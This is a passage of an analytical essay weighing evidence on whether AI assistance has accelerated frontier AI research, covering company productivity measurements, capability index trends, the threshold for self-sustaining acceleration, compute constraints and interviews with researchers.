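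Ho and Whitfill propose creating such cases deliberately. A developer could randomly assign research teams different compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the tendency of strong teams to attract more of it. They also want tests of whether methods found in small runs work in larger ones, and of how much software progress comes from better data.

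Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as compute, and suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to make this affordable. They also propose a cheaper method, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could help determine the weight on each input but would reveal little about substitution. In a CES function with equal weights, doubling labour makes progress 33% faster if ρ is −1 and 41% faster if ρ is 0, and no manager could guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

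A trial with AI agents could vary the ratio of labour to compute much more. If some groups had a thousand times as much labour per chip as others, the results predicted by ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0 would differ more than sixfold. The task would also affect what the trial measured. Each full run of the NanoGPT speedrun takes little compute, so a trial using a task like that would measure how labour substitutes for raw compute. To learn about near-frontier experiments, the developer would have to ask the agents for methods that improve a much larger model, limit how many tests they can run near that size, and then train the larger model to test the methods. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies have enough chips to do this at frontier scale.

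## Developers' measurements and researchers' accounts

Only AI companies can watch a frontier model's development from start to finish. Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of how much AI speeds up this work. Their staff seem to do many tasks several times faster than before. But in August, Anthropic did not yet think its research as a whole was moving twice as fast, and the best-known public index of AI capabilities has risen fairly steadily since 2024.

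### Measurements of work inside the companies

The simplest measure is how much code engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it doesn't bring the next model forward by as much time as a person would have needed for that work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

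In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then using internally, as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

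Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does, and with how much supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The share Claude led started at under 1%, in February according to Mint and in March according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic took the data from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that its own models did the rating. It plans to publish such figures regularly.

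The automation index doesn't measure speed. Suppose that the 26% of work Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now takes none. Research would still take 74% as long as before, making it only 1.35 times faster. Claude's help with the other work could increase this speedup, but the published levels don't show by how much.

OpenAI published its account, *Research acceleration*, in September. By its own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

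An Anthropic project shows how a fast result at small scale can fall short at large scale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They solved the small version of the problem much faster than people could, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so they didn't settle the version that matters to a developer. This is a single project, and people had chosen a problem with a clear score.

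### From individual output to the pace of research

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Estimates differ on how much faster people would have to work to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the company observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood's author is very sceptical and guesses that about fivefold would be enough, if that means everyone does their work five times faster. The post's full title adds that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines,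 so the author evidently doubts that Anthropic's staff had achieved one.

Two simple formulas can turn a speed-up in people's work, u, into a speed-up in research overall. One is Amdahl's law, with s as the share of the work that gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/u)

In the other, nothing is fixed, but extra effort has diminishing returns:

overall speed-up = u^x, with x below 1

The table chooses s and x so that overall progress doubles at the uplift each side names.

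| Uplift that doubles overall progress | Formula | Overall speed-up at 4 times | Overall speed-up at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | Fixed step | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | Diminishing returns | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | Fixed step | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | Diminishing returns | 1.8 | 20 |

All four rows are consistent with Anthropic's finding that fourfold gains in individual output have less than doubled the pace. They differ greatly at thousandfold gains, which are closer to what an intelligence explosion would involve, so today's measurements can't show whether research has a step that AI doesn't speed up. Such a step could just as well be human review as a frontier training run.

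### Capability indices since 2024

The strongest test of overall pace is whether better models arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. AI labour is an unlikely cause of either change, because AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time. Epoch points instead to the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on reinforcement learning.

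The index has since kept rising at its faster rate of about 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's main models gained 8.6 points in 259 days, or 12 points a year. OpenAI's frequent releases thus didn't come with faster progress on this measure.

Anthropic writes that improvement is accelerating, because METR's time horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven. But its own examples don't show acceleration in the last year. The horizon was four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that, so it grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they provide no evidence that coding agents have sped up progress.

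Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index rose much more sharply in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, reports that the company fitted trend lines whose slope changes at different models. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6. The estimates differ so much because few models come after the change. The post's author estimates from the graph that the index gained about eight points between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, which would previously have taken around six months.

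*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, since leaked information placed it in a new tier above Opus. If so, a bigger training run could explain the jump without any acceleration in research, and later models might return to a slower pace. The writer Ramez Naam also used Claude to convert the Mythos score to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump. The post's author hasn't verified this and suspects mistakes, because Naam's score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which suggests that AI may still be weak at research itself. That weakness would hold back progress however long training takes.

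But a steady index can't rule out a recent acceleration. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a threefold algorithmic gain each year adds about seven points a year to the index. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, the index would rise by about 21 points a year instead of 14. After three months, it would be less than two points above the trend, which is within the uncertainty of a single model's score.

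Long training runs delay the evidence further. If researchers became much faster in March 2026, their ideas could enter a three-month run starting in June, and the model would appear in September at the earliest. Developers can apply some improvements sooner, in post-training. A steady index through the summer of 2026 is therefore good evidence about AI assistance in 2025 but weak evidence about assistance since then.

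### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to feed on itself. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that capabilities grow ever faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. It happens when

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

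The return to research is r from Jones's equation. They set it to 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The last term is their slope of 6.5 index points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

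To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the Claude Code coding agent in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and they use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll as the benefit for Opus 4.8. That works out to 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made research more than nine times as productive.

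Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result, as the next table shows. The alternative inputs in the table are other figures from their paper, except for the 5% spending share and the timing of the gain, which are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
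|---|---|---|
| Original values | 15% | 9% |
| AI made researchers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting post-training and other gains | 7% | 9% |
| AI labour is 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold every six months | 21% | 9% |

The third row matters most for what happens next because Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. A recent value could be above the threshold even if the 16-point average is below it. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues' paper when they write that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. That statement therefore depends on a poll of one company's employees and on an assumed starting point.

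Like Jones's equation, the condition leaves out how long a training run takes. A developer that passed the threshold might still have to wait months for a new model to provide the extra help.

### AI researchers and experiments on the same chips

An AI that does research needs chips both to run itself and to run its experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running its own coding agents) had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The quoted statement doesn't give the share itself, but the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

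If this share of research compute rose from 0.2% to 20% on a fixed stock of chips, everything else in research would lose about a fifth of its compute. But OpenAI's stock isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's research compute grew at that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold in six months, and experiments and training would have about 1.5 times as much as before, even after the rise to 20%. In a software intelligence explosion, however, the chips for AI researchers would have to come from other uses.

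Competition for compute could become severe if there are many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, assuming that they cost no more to run than today's systems and that OpenAI stops serving customers. If they shared the roughly $9 billion of R&D compute that Epoch AI expected OpenAI to buy in 2025, each would have about $450 a year for experiments. A test costing 1% as much as GPT-4.5's final training run would use the yearly budgets of nearly 9,000 of them.

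In practice, a developer would run fewer AI researchers and give each of them more compute. If it wants the fastest progress, it should move chips to AI researchers until another chip is equally useful there and in experiments. The split it chooses is then evidence of how much it values each. Cunningham and colleagues use this idea for a second way of estimating the middle term of their condition:

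gain in research effort per index point = γ × share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers

Here γ measures how many extra copies of an AI researcher a one-point improvement is worth. Older estimates range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies. To reach the 15% threshold with a γ of 0.3, a developer would need to spend about half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers. With a γ of 0.15, even the whole budget would barely be enough. The 9% estimate implies that 29 to 58% of the budget is spent this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is probably still low. So either the poll overstates the gain or the old values of γ are too low for today's models. Companies have published almost nothing about this spending.

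Anthropic's account of what limits research is also largely about compute. *When AI builds itself* says that carrying out research takes almost no human time, "even if it still has costs in compute". Anthropic expects that if AI builds its successors without people, the availability of compute, or how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, will determine the pace of progress. The possible obstacles it mentions include chip manufacturing, electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips. It doesn't mention the length of training runs, though slow connections between chips are one reason a developer can't shorten them.

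### Interviews with researchers

Interviews with researchers could reveal delays that the companies' figures leave out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes two earlier interview studies. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers in 2024 about the tasks in AI research and when AI might do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, and to say where the extra labour would speed up progress and what would hold it back. Samples this small can show which limits occur to researchers, but not how common a view is.

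Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Limits on compute came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Some of the 11 saw compute as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

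The study doesn't separate large runs from small experiments. Its interviewers asked about constraints in general, so we can't tell how many of the 11 meant a shortage of chips rather than long waits. A few answers do address scale. One PhD student would consider it a milestone if an AI proposed a new post-training approach and verified that it worked at "30 billion scale", presumably meaning a model with 30 billion parameters. That is far larger than a NanoGPT speedrun but well below a frontier run, so this student's milestone requires a test at substantial scale, but not at the largest.

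A researcher at a non-profit suggested a smaller demonstration, in which an AI trains a seven-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself. This would show that AI can manage every stage of training, but not that it could shorten a run on 100,000 chips.

Others were more concerned with people than chips. A researcher at a frontier company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones.

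In early 2026, people still seem to have had better research judgement than AI models. Anthropic repeated its judgement test on 127 cases in which the researcher had chosen well instead of making a wrong turn, and its models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time.

In ten interviews, participants also said that a developer with limited compute might keep its best AI for its own research rather than sell access to customers. A former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. This fits OpenAI's later shift towards inference for coding. However, the interviews took place before AI wrote most of the code at these companies, and Field alone devised the categories and sorted the comments into them.

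### Explanations for the gap

The bottleneck-shift view predicts a large gain in task speed and a smaller gain in overall pace. But the same pattern would appear if AI were less useful than its output suggests, or if work piled up waiting for human review. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude has written more code, and employees now have many more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

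Diminishing returns could also explain the gap. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" by improving only some of the algorithms used in training. If two processes each use half the compute and AI makes one infinitely efficient, total efficiency only doubles. Progress then slows until someone improves the other process, even if every training run is short.

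Large runs could matter for their size as well as their length. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability depends on algorithms (A) and training compute (T) as follows:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

When training compute (T) is 100, raising algorithmic quality (A) from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the developer trains with more compute, so AI researchers could find better algorithms every week without producing a better model. Shorter runs wouldn't help, because the developer would need a bigger run.

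A developer's internal records could tell these explanations apart.

| Main cause of the gap | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| AI is less useful than its output suggests | Teams take as long as before to reach a tested recipe, even with chips and reviewers available |
| Human review | Finished code and results wait for people |
| Too few chips for experiments | Jobs wait for chips, and extra chips help a team more than extra AI labour |
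| Diminishing returns | Teams run more experiments for each useful improvement, with little waiting |
| Algorithms that need larger runs | Gains are small at today's scale but grow in larger tests |
| Long frontier runs | Research between runs gets shorter, runs do not, and important decisions wait for their results |

Several of these causes could operate at once, and their importance could change from one generation to the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data on algorithmic efficiency, AI's contribution to research, and spending on staff, experiments and inference. Those figures would help with most rows but not the last, because a company could publish all of them without revealing how long its runs take or what its researchers can't decide until a run ends.

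That would require a company to record the dates of each stage for several model generations in a row, from the first small test of an idea to the day its own researchers start using the finished model. It would also have to note which decisions waited for the frontier run. An outsider may soon be able to check such records. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them a level of access to internal systems and data comparable to its own employees' access.
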